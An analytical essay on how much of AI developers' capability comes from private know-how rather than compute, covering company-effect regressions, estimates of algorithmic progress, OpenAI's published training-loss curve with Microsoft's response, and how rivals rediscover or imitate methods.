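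Teams also judge ideas together. No American weapon design went into production without intensive review, and MacKenzie describes younger designers asking experienced colleagues to confirm their results. A research group that is good at catching its members' mistakes can lose one member without much harm, but the person who leaves may perform worse elsewhere because nobody there will catch their mistakes.

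Companies also build know-how into code and tools. For example, *Revisiting reliability in large-scale machine learning research clusters* reports that Meta's research clusters run health checks on every machine every five minutes, and that the checks are connected to the software that assigns work to machines. These checks keep running when employees leave. They would also be less useful to a departing employee's new employer if it rents its chips, because connecting software so closely to someone else's hardware would be harder.

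An organization can keep its tools after losing the people who understand them, though. During the pause in American nuclear testing, the laboratories kept their computer programs but lost some of the people who knew where the programs went wrong. An AI company could similarly end up with a limit or a filter that nobody dares to remove, because the engineer who knew why it was there has left.

### Tools, open reports and coding agents

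One objection is that all this describes a young field, and that developers are now turning the skill into software and teaching materials that anyone can copy. There is good evidence for this. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) is a set of course slides for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training large language models. It teaches lessons from real runs on two of the laboratory's machines, including how to restart training automatically after a failure. *L4* aims to diagnose failures automatically from a training job's logs. A new team that uses such material should need far fewer manual restarts than Meta did in 2022.

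Software is also easier to copy than a laser. Two teams can run exactly the same code with the same settings and compare the results, whereas the laser builders could not be sure that two sets of electrodes were the same, or whether the difference mattered. This seriously weakens any argument from lasers and bombs to AI, and a written account probably helps an AI team more than it helped Collins's physicists. Meta's team trained a model of GPT-3's size without a published logbook from OpenAI, which supports this. But the team may have had help from people with relevant experience, so its success doesn't prove that documents were enough.

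Buying good tools worked less well for Iraq. Its nuclear weapons programme, which began in the mid-1970s, thoroughly searched the published literature and bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, but it still had no bomb by 1991. Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route to nuclear material, but MacKenzie cites a lack of skilled personnel as the programme's main weakness. Even a very detailed report may leave the reader with questions. When a later article on the TEA laser gave scale drawings and part numbers, one American laboratory began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

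A distinction the nuclear designers made may explain how both sides can be right. They agreed that judgement matters most for highly refined weapons, which fail if conditions change slightly. Simpler and larger designs tolerate more variation, and the need for judgement in making them is more open to dispute. Training a model of a size that others managed two years ago is probably becoming more like making the simpler weapons, because the common failures and their remedies are in reports, courses and software. Training a model larger than anyone has attempted is likely to produce failures that these sources don't cover. A rival can copy DeepSeek's two remedies for unstable training, but even DeepSeek does not fully understand them, so the rival cannot know whether they will work for a model ten times the size.

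If so, followers can copy older know-how fairly easily, while the leaders keep gaining more from new runs. This ties know-how to computing power, since only a developer with enough chips can gain experience with the largest runs. A developer's share of compute then reflects some of this advantage, but not the extra know-how of a team that has learned more than others from the same number of runs.

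AI coding agents could make more of this know-how easy to copy. An agent that can read every log, message and failed experiment in a company might give a new employee much of what she would otherwise have to learn from colleagues. It would help less with judgements that nobody recorded, unless it ran enough experiments to develop its own. The benefit would go first to companies that have long internal records and assistants trained on them, such as Google. A rival would not get that knowledge from a public version of the same tool. But if a model learned what hundreds of engineers knew, a thief could get that knowledge by copying the model's weights, whereas previously a rival would have had to hire many of the engineers.

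## Estimating a developer's own efficiency from public model data

Outsiders rarely see a developer's unpublished methods or its engineers' judgement, but they can see how well its models perform. If two companies release models at about the same time, trained with the same compute, and one model does much better on tests, its developer probably knows something the other does not. With data on hundreds of models, a regression can make this comparison for many developers at once. It estimates a company effect for each developer, which is the part of performance associated with that developer after accounting for compute and release date.

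Mertens and colleagues at MIT did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Most of the models are open-weight and come from a public leaderboard. Because 770 of them derive from only 211 base models, the 809 are not independent attempts at training a model.

### The regression

The equation for model i, which developer j released in period t, is:

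Yᵢ = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(cᵢ) + δ_t + ν_j + εᵢ

- Yᵢ is the model's score y (corrected for lucky guesses) converted to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 80% has log-odds of about 1.4.
- β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.
- cᵢ is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute, which came out at 0.79.
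- δ_t is progress that all developers share. It compares models from October 2023 to June 2024, and from July 2024 to March 2025, with those from the first year.
- ν_j is the company effect. Ten major developers have their own, and the comparison group is small developers.
- εᵢ is whatever remains, such as a model's specialisation, good or bad luck in training, or an error in the data.

Scores are converted to log-odds because they cannot go above 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple explanation of how scores depend on compute. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is its average error. It then gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT). Since L falls steadily as compute grows, the score follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving for weak models, climbing quickly in the middle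 and flattening near the top. Log-odds make that curve nearly straight, so a given multiple of compute adds about the same amount to the log-odds at any score.

The formula M = 10^(ν_j / β_c) then converts a company effect into a multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, and 1.407 / 0.789 is about 1.78, so a small developer would have needed about 60 times (10^1.78) as much compute to match Microsoft's models.

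For a model that scores 50% on a test, an efficiency advantage of 2.3 times adds 0.79 × log₁₀(2.3), or 0.29, to the log-odds and raises the score to about 57%. An advantage of 60 times adds 1.4 and raises it to about 80%. For a model that scores 90%, the same advantages raise the score to only 92% and 97%. Two developers can therefore get nearly equal scores on an old test even if one is far more efficient. For comparison, the 2.8-fold gap in compute between the first and fifth frontier laboratories at the end of 2025 would add about nine points to the score of a model at 50%.

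### Company effects

Mertens and colleagues found that all ten major developers got more out of their compute than small developers did, but estimates of how much more vary widely. The paper gives multiples of 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. The other multiples in the table are calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Developer | Company effect in log-odds (standard error) | Equivalent multiple of compute |
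|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 |

The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically significant. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from roughly a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to about 550 times it. Much of this uncertainty arises because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no small models in the data, so the regression has to extrapolate how a small developer would have done with vastly more compute. A small error in the slope produces a large error in that estimate. The study therefore provides very little information about the efficiency of three of the companies that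 matter most for a hidden lead.

Microsoft's and Nvidia's small standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. Mertens and colleagues grouped the errors by developer, which largely leaves the variation among a developer's own models out of the standard error for that developer's effect. This variation is large. After accounting for company, period and compute, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th percentile. Someone who judged a company by one or two unusually efficient releases could easily overestimate the company's efficiency.

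The ranking also changes with the amount of compute used to train the models. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on the 122 models from the ten major developers, split into a half with more compute and a half with less. In the full sample, Microsoft is about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but in the half with more compute, the coefficients imply that the two differ by a factor of only 1.3. Nvidia falls from first in the full sample to last by a wide margin in that half, perhaps because a few unusual models represent it there. These results cast doubt on the idea that each company has a single efficiency across all the models it trains.

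### How much of the variation companies explain

A company effect can be large without explaining much of the difference between models, because models differ in compute by far more than companies differ in efficiency. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. The regression explains 53% of the variation in log-odds, but dividing that between compute, period and company is difficult because they are correlated. For instance, a company with a lot of compute may also release most of its models late, and the variation that both factors could explain is then attributed to whichever enters the regression first. A Shapley decomposition deals with this by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the fit.

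Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation and model-specific factors account for 47%. Mertens and colleagues put the share of company effects at 14–18% in one place and 14–34% in another. The first range covers the full sample and the 122 models from major developers, both of which include models of every size. Shares as high as 34% appear only when they split those 122 models by compute. Models within each half differ less in compute, so compute explains less of the variation and the companies' share rises, even if each company's skill is unchanged. Each half also has only 61 models from up to ten developers, so company terms will explain some of the variation by chance.

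The paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation that covers only the best-scoring model in each period. For each of these models, Mertens and colleagues calculated what share of the equation's total came from each term. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last.

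They also broke down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for 2.9 in the regression, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference in company effects added 0.3. The remaining term was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B did relative to other Meta models. Epoch AI reached a broadly similar conclusion in its 2024 work on pretraining, which covered a longer period. It attributed 60–95% of the gains to more compute and data and the rest to new algorithms.

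Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. This is reasonable if a rival has thousands of times as much compute, since no company effect in the study comes close to offsetting that. But their calculation compares two models released well over a year apart, so it explains why models improved, not why one laboratory is ahead of another at a given time. The largest laboratories differ in compute by a factor of about 3. Using the study's slope, that difference corresponds to 0.35 in log-odds, compared with 2.9 for the 5,000-fold growth in compute. A modest difference in efficiency would cancel it. So even if compute drives almost all progress at the frontier, it may be a poor guide to which laboratory leads.

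### Uncertain compute figures

Even the claim about progress depends on figures that OpenAI has never published. For 16 models, including large closed ones, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website whose estimates they acknowledge are very uncertain. Any error in these counts distorts the estimated company effect. If OpenAI's models used a tenth of the estimated compute, OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as the regression suggests.

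Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 models and found that compute was still the largest factor at the frontier. With them removed, the best model of the last period is DeepSeek-V3, which used about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B rather than 5,000 times. However, the paper's figures for this comparison are inconsistent. The two models' scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, imply a rise of 1.8 in log-odds, but the paper gives a total of 2.5, and the contributions listed beside it add up to only 1.2.

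The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 10^25.8 FLOP, also looks too high. It matches what the formula gives for all of the model's 671 billion parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, but V3 is a mixture of experts with only 37 billion active parameters. Counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, compute would then explain about a quarter of the improvement between the two models. DeepSeek's company effect, the lowest of the ten, would also be too low.

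The slope is also uncertain. In the half of the major developers' models with more compute, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, even the estimated 5,000-fold growth in compute explains about two thirds of the improvement up to GPT-4.5. Extra compute may help large models less on this test. The lower slope could also be an artefact, because random errors in the compute figures make any relationship with compute look weaker than it is. Compute is probably still very important at the frontier, but a range as narrow as 80–90% is hard to justify on this evidence.

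### What a company effect includes

Mertens and colleagues define a developer's "secret sauce" broadly to include fine-tuning methods, good datasets, skilled engineering and the larger models the developer uses as teachers. Because cᵢ excludes a teacher model's compute, distillation inflates the company effect, sometimes enormously. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute.

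The two companies with the largest effects, Microsoft and Nvidia, both relied on this kind of help. Microsoft's result probably owes a lot to its Phi models, which were trained heavily on synthetic data. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on the test, and it needed 50 times less compute than Google's Flan-UL2, which had passed that level in early 2023. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down one of its larger models and training the result on the larger model's outputs, and the paper's compute figure appears to cover only that last stage. Making good small models with little compute is a commercial advantage, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft or Nvidia could have trained a better frontier model than OpenAI with the same chips.

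The regression also gives each company a single effect for the whole period. A company that was mediocre in 2023 and excellent in 2025 gets an average of the two, and its improvement is counted among the model-specific factors. Some of the 41-fold spread within companies may therefore reflect improvement over time. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per company to check this.

The estimated effects depend on the test used. When they repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5 times to 11 times and the spread within companies rose from 41 times to 186 times. They suggest that some developers may have concentrated on mathematics. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found similar specialisation when they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Anthropic's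 Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A company effect based on MMLU-Pro would therefore miss much of what Anthropic is good at.

The sample also ends just as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were becoming standard. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included the ten, frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. OpenAI had that method before its rivals did, so excluding these models removes one of the clearest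 recent cases of a secret technique.

### How fast methods improve across the field

To estimate how much of a model's efficiency is its developer's own, an analyst has to know how fast other developers are improving. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the middle of their first period and the middle of their last, or about 3.4 times a year. However, the whole gain had appeared by the second of the three periods. Among the ten major developers alone, the estimate was only 2.2 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

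Other estimates of the yearly rate differ even more. Ho and colleagues modelled capability as k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation share a recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result is very sensitive to k. Using k from the first two generations of Llama gives factors of 5 and 4 a year, while using k from Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. They left out distilled models, so their estimate avoids one of the problems with the company effects.

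MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, found the model that reached each capability level with the least compute and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. This method can go badly wrong when there are few models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, did about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a decline of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. The obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI was more efficient than xAI, in which case the result reflects a difference between companies rather than progress over time.

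The same confusion can affect more careful estimates. Epoch AI's 2024 model, which estimated growth of about 3 times a year, assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, who led that work, now calls this clearly false. He credits Parker Whitfill with showing that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower.

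Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can change one method while holding everything else fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. An analyst who multiplies the separate gains from a laboratory's known techniques is likely to overestimate its lead.

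The transformer was the main exception, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Epoch AI took its figure of more than 20,000 times from an earlier version of this work. In the revised version, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023 and get a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments.

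Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that if developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, Epoch AI's method would still show years of algorithmic progress, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing as models got larger. Byrnes thinks that core training methods, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

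Byrnes is also sceptical of a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the rate is about 4-fold a year. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a laboratory might buy more chips, see their utilisation fall from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run, and then get it back to 60% through clever engineering. Amodei might count the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation would be counting the same gain twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

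Better data could explain part of the difference between high and low estimates. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling all progress that compute does not explain "algorithmic". Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency 12 times, and six years of better recipes improved it 3.7 times. Together they improved it about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for more mediocre text. Their result still suggests that the data mixture could be an important source of a company effect.

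| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Core training methods, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla | up to 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public recipes and data, in small models | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Individual methods, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a given error | about 3× |
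| Ho and colleagues | Models up to 2025 | Training compute for a given capability at the frontier | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least training compute that reaches a given capability | 16× to 60× |

Some of these rates are compatible. If a company distils a small model from a large one, the compute needed to reach last year's capability can fall very quickly while core training methods hardly change. MIRI's rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast followers can catch up with an existing model, but a poor one to how fast a leading laboratory's own methods improve or how long a secret technique keeps its value.

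The disagreement about scale matters more for finding hidden leads. If progress comes from many small improvements that work equally well at any size, a developer's small public models are good evidence of what it could do with a large one. But if it comes from a few methods that help mainly at large scale, the most valuable secret might make no difference to small models. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the benefit of extra compute increased over their three periods. Their estimates rose slightly but were too uncertain to show whether it had.

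It is more useful to compare the leading laboratories with each other. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in late 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. That gap is a little over four months of progress at the frontier's pace at the time. With their average k, it also corresponds to a factor of about 3.3 in training compute (e^(0.2/0.168)), or between 3 and 5 across the three generations of Llama. If one of those laboratories had methods ten times as efficient as another's, it must either have trained its model with at most about a third to a half of the other's compute or have left a better model unreleased.

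## Internal training loss as a measure of unseen progress

Outsiders who test released models cannot tell whether a laboratory is holding back a better one. The laboratory's own training figures would help, because they show how well a model predicts text or code long before it becomes a product. Laboratories usually treat these figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a series of them, from GPT-3.5 to a model it had not yet released.

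### Log-perplexity

The published figure is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token. To calculate it, a developer gives the model material that was not in its training data and records the probability pᵢ that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Suppose a model gave the next four tokens of a program probabilities of 90%, 50%, 40% and 20%. The errors, which are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, are 0.11, 0.69, 0.92 and 1.61, and they average 0.83. Perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. If a better model raised only the last probability, from 20% to 40%, the average error would fall to 0.66. A small fall in the average can therefore come from a large improvement on a few difficult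 tokens.

Small differences also add up over a long passage. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 would give a typical 100-token passage about 3 million times (e^15) the probability that a model at 0.91 would. This helps explain why laboratories care about the second decimal place, although it doesn't make the model 3 million times more useful, since a program can usually be written in many ways.

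### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the series in a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test material is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, much like the code OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's final error. The last column of the table shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the correct token, calculated from the published figures assuming natural logarithms.

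| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki adds that new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once losses fell below 0.8. He doesn't name the model at 0.76. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and he recalls that after the upgrade the answers arrived one after another in a single Slack thread.

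On the post's chart, Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Starting with GPT-5.3, the loss falls steeply through GPT-6.2, and it is lower still for the next internal model. OpenAI published the chart five days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so it already had a noticeably better base model than the one underlying its newest product.

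OpenAI's products improved so much during the flat stretch in training loss that nobody could have worked it out from test results. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Models that do not reason at length gained only 6 points a year. This fits Zvi's conclusion that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. An observer who saw only the loss would also have missed one of OpenAI's clearest leads, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss at all.

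OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI's explanation suggests that automated research was not the main cause, but it leaves open how much of the fall came from long-term research and how much from compute.

### Microsoft's result on the same test

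Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, replied the same day with figures for two Microsoft models. MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which he called "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The older MAI-1 Base had scored 0.878 (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*).

Such a comparison is rare because two developers need the same test material and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's private code, which Suleyman described as a special case. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokenizer, which LabIndex reports it had already adopted for MAI-1 Base to fit its existing systems.

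The tokenizer matters because longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose two equally good models each make a total error of 240 on the same 1,000 bytes of code. If one tokenizer splits the code into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the first model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the second 0.96. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models the same score, about 0.35 bits per byte (240 / ln 2 / 1,000). Suleyman suggested that laboratories may need to report bits per byte for this reason. They would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

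Microsoft's result is self-reported, but it is more informative than most claims about rival models. It suggests that a company outside the five frontier laboratories whose chips Epoch AI counted can get close to a fairly recent OpenAI base model. It is weaker evidence of how quickly other rivals could do so, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and has confidential technical information about OpenAI's models. Microsoft has not said whether that information helped it train its own models.

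### Doubts about the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small. He also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while OpenAI's models since GPT-4o have used one with about 200,000.

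A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 rather than 0.91. Later models would look worse than they were, and the flat stretch would hide some real progress. A tokenizer change could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

However, the choice of test material could affect that fall. OpenAI's codebase is a sensible test for a company that wants its models to write code, but loss may fall faster on it than on other material if OpenAI trains on more code or filters it better. Pachocki used the codebase because it is the measure OpenAI relies on most today. He acknowledges that it would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and suggests using general text to compare those models with modern ones. A second curve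 on general text would help show how much of the recent improvement is specific to code.

### Better methods or more compute

Even a perfectly measured loss would not show why a model improved. A better method affects the loss L roughly as if it multiplied the compute C in OpenAI's GPT-4 formula by some efficiency E:

L = a(E × C)^b + c

Doubling compute and doubling efficiency have the same effect on L, so an outsider can infer at most effective compute, E × C, from the loss. To find E, they would also need each model's training compute. For example, Zvi notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, so OpenAI may have reached a similar loss a year later with far less compute, but an outsider can't confirm this from the chart. The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 could also hide better methods if OpenAI used them to make models cheaper rather than better.

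The unknown floor c makes even effective compute uncertain. Nobody can predict code perfectly, because programmers make arbitrary choices, and OpenAI does not know how much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Suppose b is −0.1. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 17 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 95 times as much if it is 0.5. An outsider who learned that OpenAI had used 17 times the compute would conclude in the first case that its methods had not improved, and in the second that they had become more than five times as efficient. These values of b and c are invented, but a developer could publish real ones by training several smaller models with the same recipe and reporting the loss and compute of each.

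Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) comes close to this. Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, trained models with its current recipe at several scales and measured their loss on private code. The model trained with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP reached 0.202 bits per byte, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Ten times as much compute lowered that to 0.194. An observer can thus separate the effect of extra compute from the efficiency of the recipe. Magic estimates from its fitted curve that the recipe needs 48 times less compute than DeepSeek's to reach the same loss.

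That figure depends heavily on the test. Magic's advantage over the same DeepSeek model is 21 times on mathematics papers and 127 times on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic has not released the model, so outsiders cannot check its results. The Magic model that had matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on code solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems after a short period of reinforcement learning, compared with 65% for the DeepSeek model. Magic presumes that its rivals used far more compute for reinforcement learning, which may explain much of the difference. But a company relying on loss alone would have thought the two models were about equally good.

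Microsoft has made a similar claim about OpenAI. On 15 October, Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which cites Business Insider. Five weeks later, he used the more cautious phrase "in the same ballpark" in public. Nobody has independently verified the compute figure, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

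If the claim is right, Microsoft's methods and data were about four times as efficient on this measure. Some of that may reflect a later start. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, methods and data six months newer would be 3.2 times as efficient even if Microsoft had no advantage of its own.

Outsiders can at least estimate the size of Microsoft's run from Faisal's report that it took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. If each chip managed 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate for this hardware, the run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put OpenAI's run at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI could confirm or refute the claim by publishing one number.

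### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published mainly to propose that frontier developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. He worries that AI could produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. The proposal sets no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS. Reuters reported that it also does not specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

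One clear advantage of a limit on loss over a limit on compute is that better methods count towards it. A developer with secret methods could stay under a compute limit while training a much stronger model than its rivals. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a personal capacity that perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason, since efficiency gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

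But a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put all its remaining effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that this could still improve its models a great deal. A developer could also keep its score high by training on less of the kind of material the test contains. The limit would therefore need other measurements alongside it, as Pachocki accepts.

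It is also unclear how closely loss and dangerous abilities are related. Pachocki thinks lower loss produces new abilities, but concedes that nobody could have predicted which would appear at which level. Zvi objects that almost everything about these models improves over time, so a jump in mathematical ability at a loss of 0.76 does not show that the lower loss caused it. The model's post-training may also have improved. OpenAI could test whether loss is the cause by giving the same post-training to base models with different losses.

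Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS, though this seems to be a general caution rather than a reply to Pachocki. By late November, neither Google nor Anthropic had published comparable figures. Anthropic may have had little choice, since it had recently gone public and was in a legally restricted quiet period until 14 December. Zvi called on both companies to publish, because the trend within one family of models is informative even if the numbers cannot at first be compared with OpenAI's. That trend would show whether Anthropic's or Google's pretraining had also accelerated in 2026, but not which of the three companies had the best base model.

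## Rediscovery, imitation and training on a rival's outputs

Microsoft had confidential information about OpenAI's models when it came close to matching one of them. Developers without such access also catch up. They may find the same method themselves, treat a rival's success as proof that something can be done, or train on the rival's outputs.

### Independent discovery

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each worked out natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that such cases are normal, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine.

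Merton's sample contained only multiple discoveries, which are made independently by more than one scientist, so it could not show how common they are. He claimed they are the rule partly because scientists abandon projects when someone else publishes first. He thought many more discoveries would have been multiple if those scientists had not seen the published work. AI laboratories that keep their methods secret no longer alert rivals in this way, so several of them may be making the same discoveries without knowing it.

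The psychologist Dean Simonton (1979) argued that chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, and the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. Then 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. If AI research works this way, a company could keep a method to itself for years because nobody else happens to find it.

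Rediscovery is probably more likely in AI than that, because leading developers read the same papers, face the same limits on memory and communication between chips, and try to do well on the same tests. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam described the variational autoencoder, a kind of network that can generate new data. Less than a month later, a team at DeepMind described nearly the same method.

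The number of rivals also matters. Suppose four developers are working on a problem that a fifth has secretly solved, and each has a 20% chance of solving it in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59% in the first year (1 − 0.8⁴) and 83% within two years. The secret would probably not stay exclusive for long, even though most of the rivals might never find it. This assumes that each developer's chance of success is independent of the others'. If they all share a mistaken belief that the method cannot work, the chance that any of them finds it is much lower.

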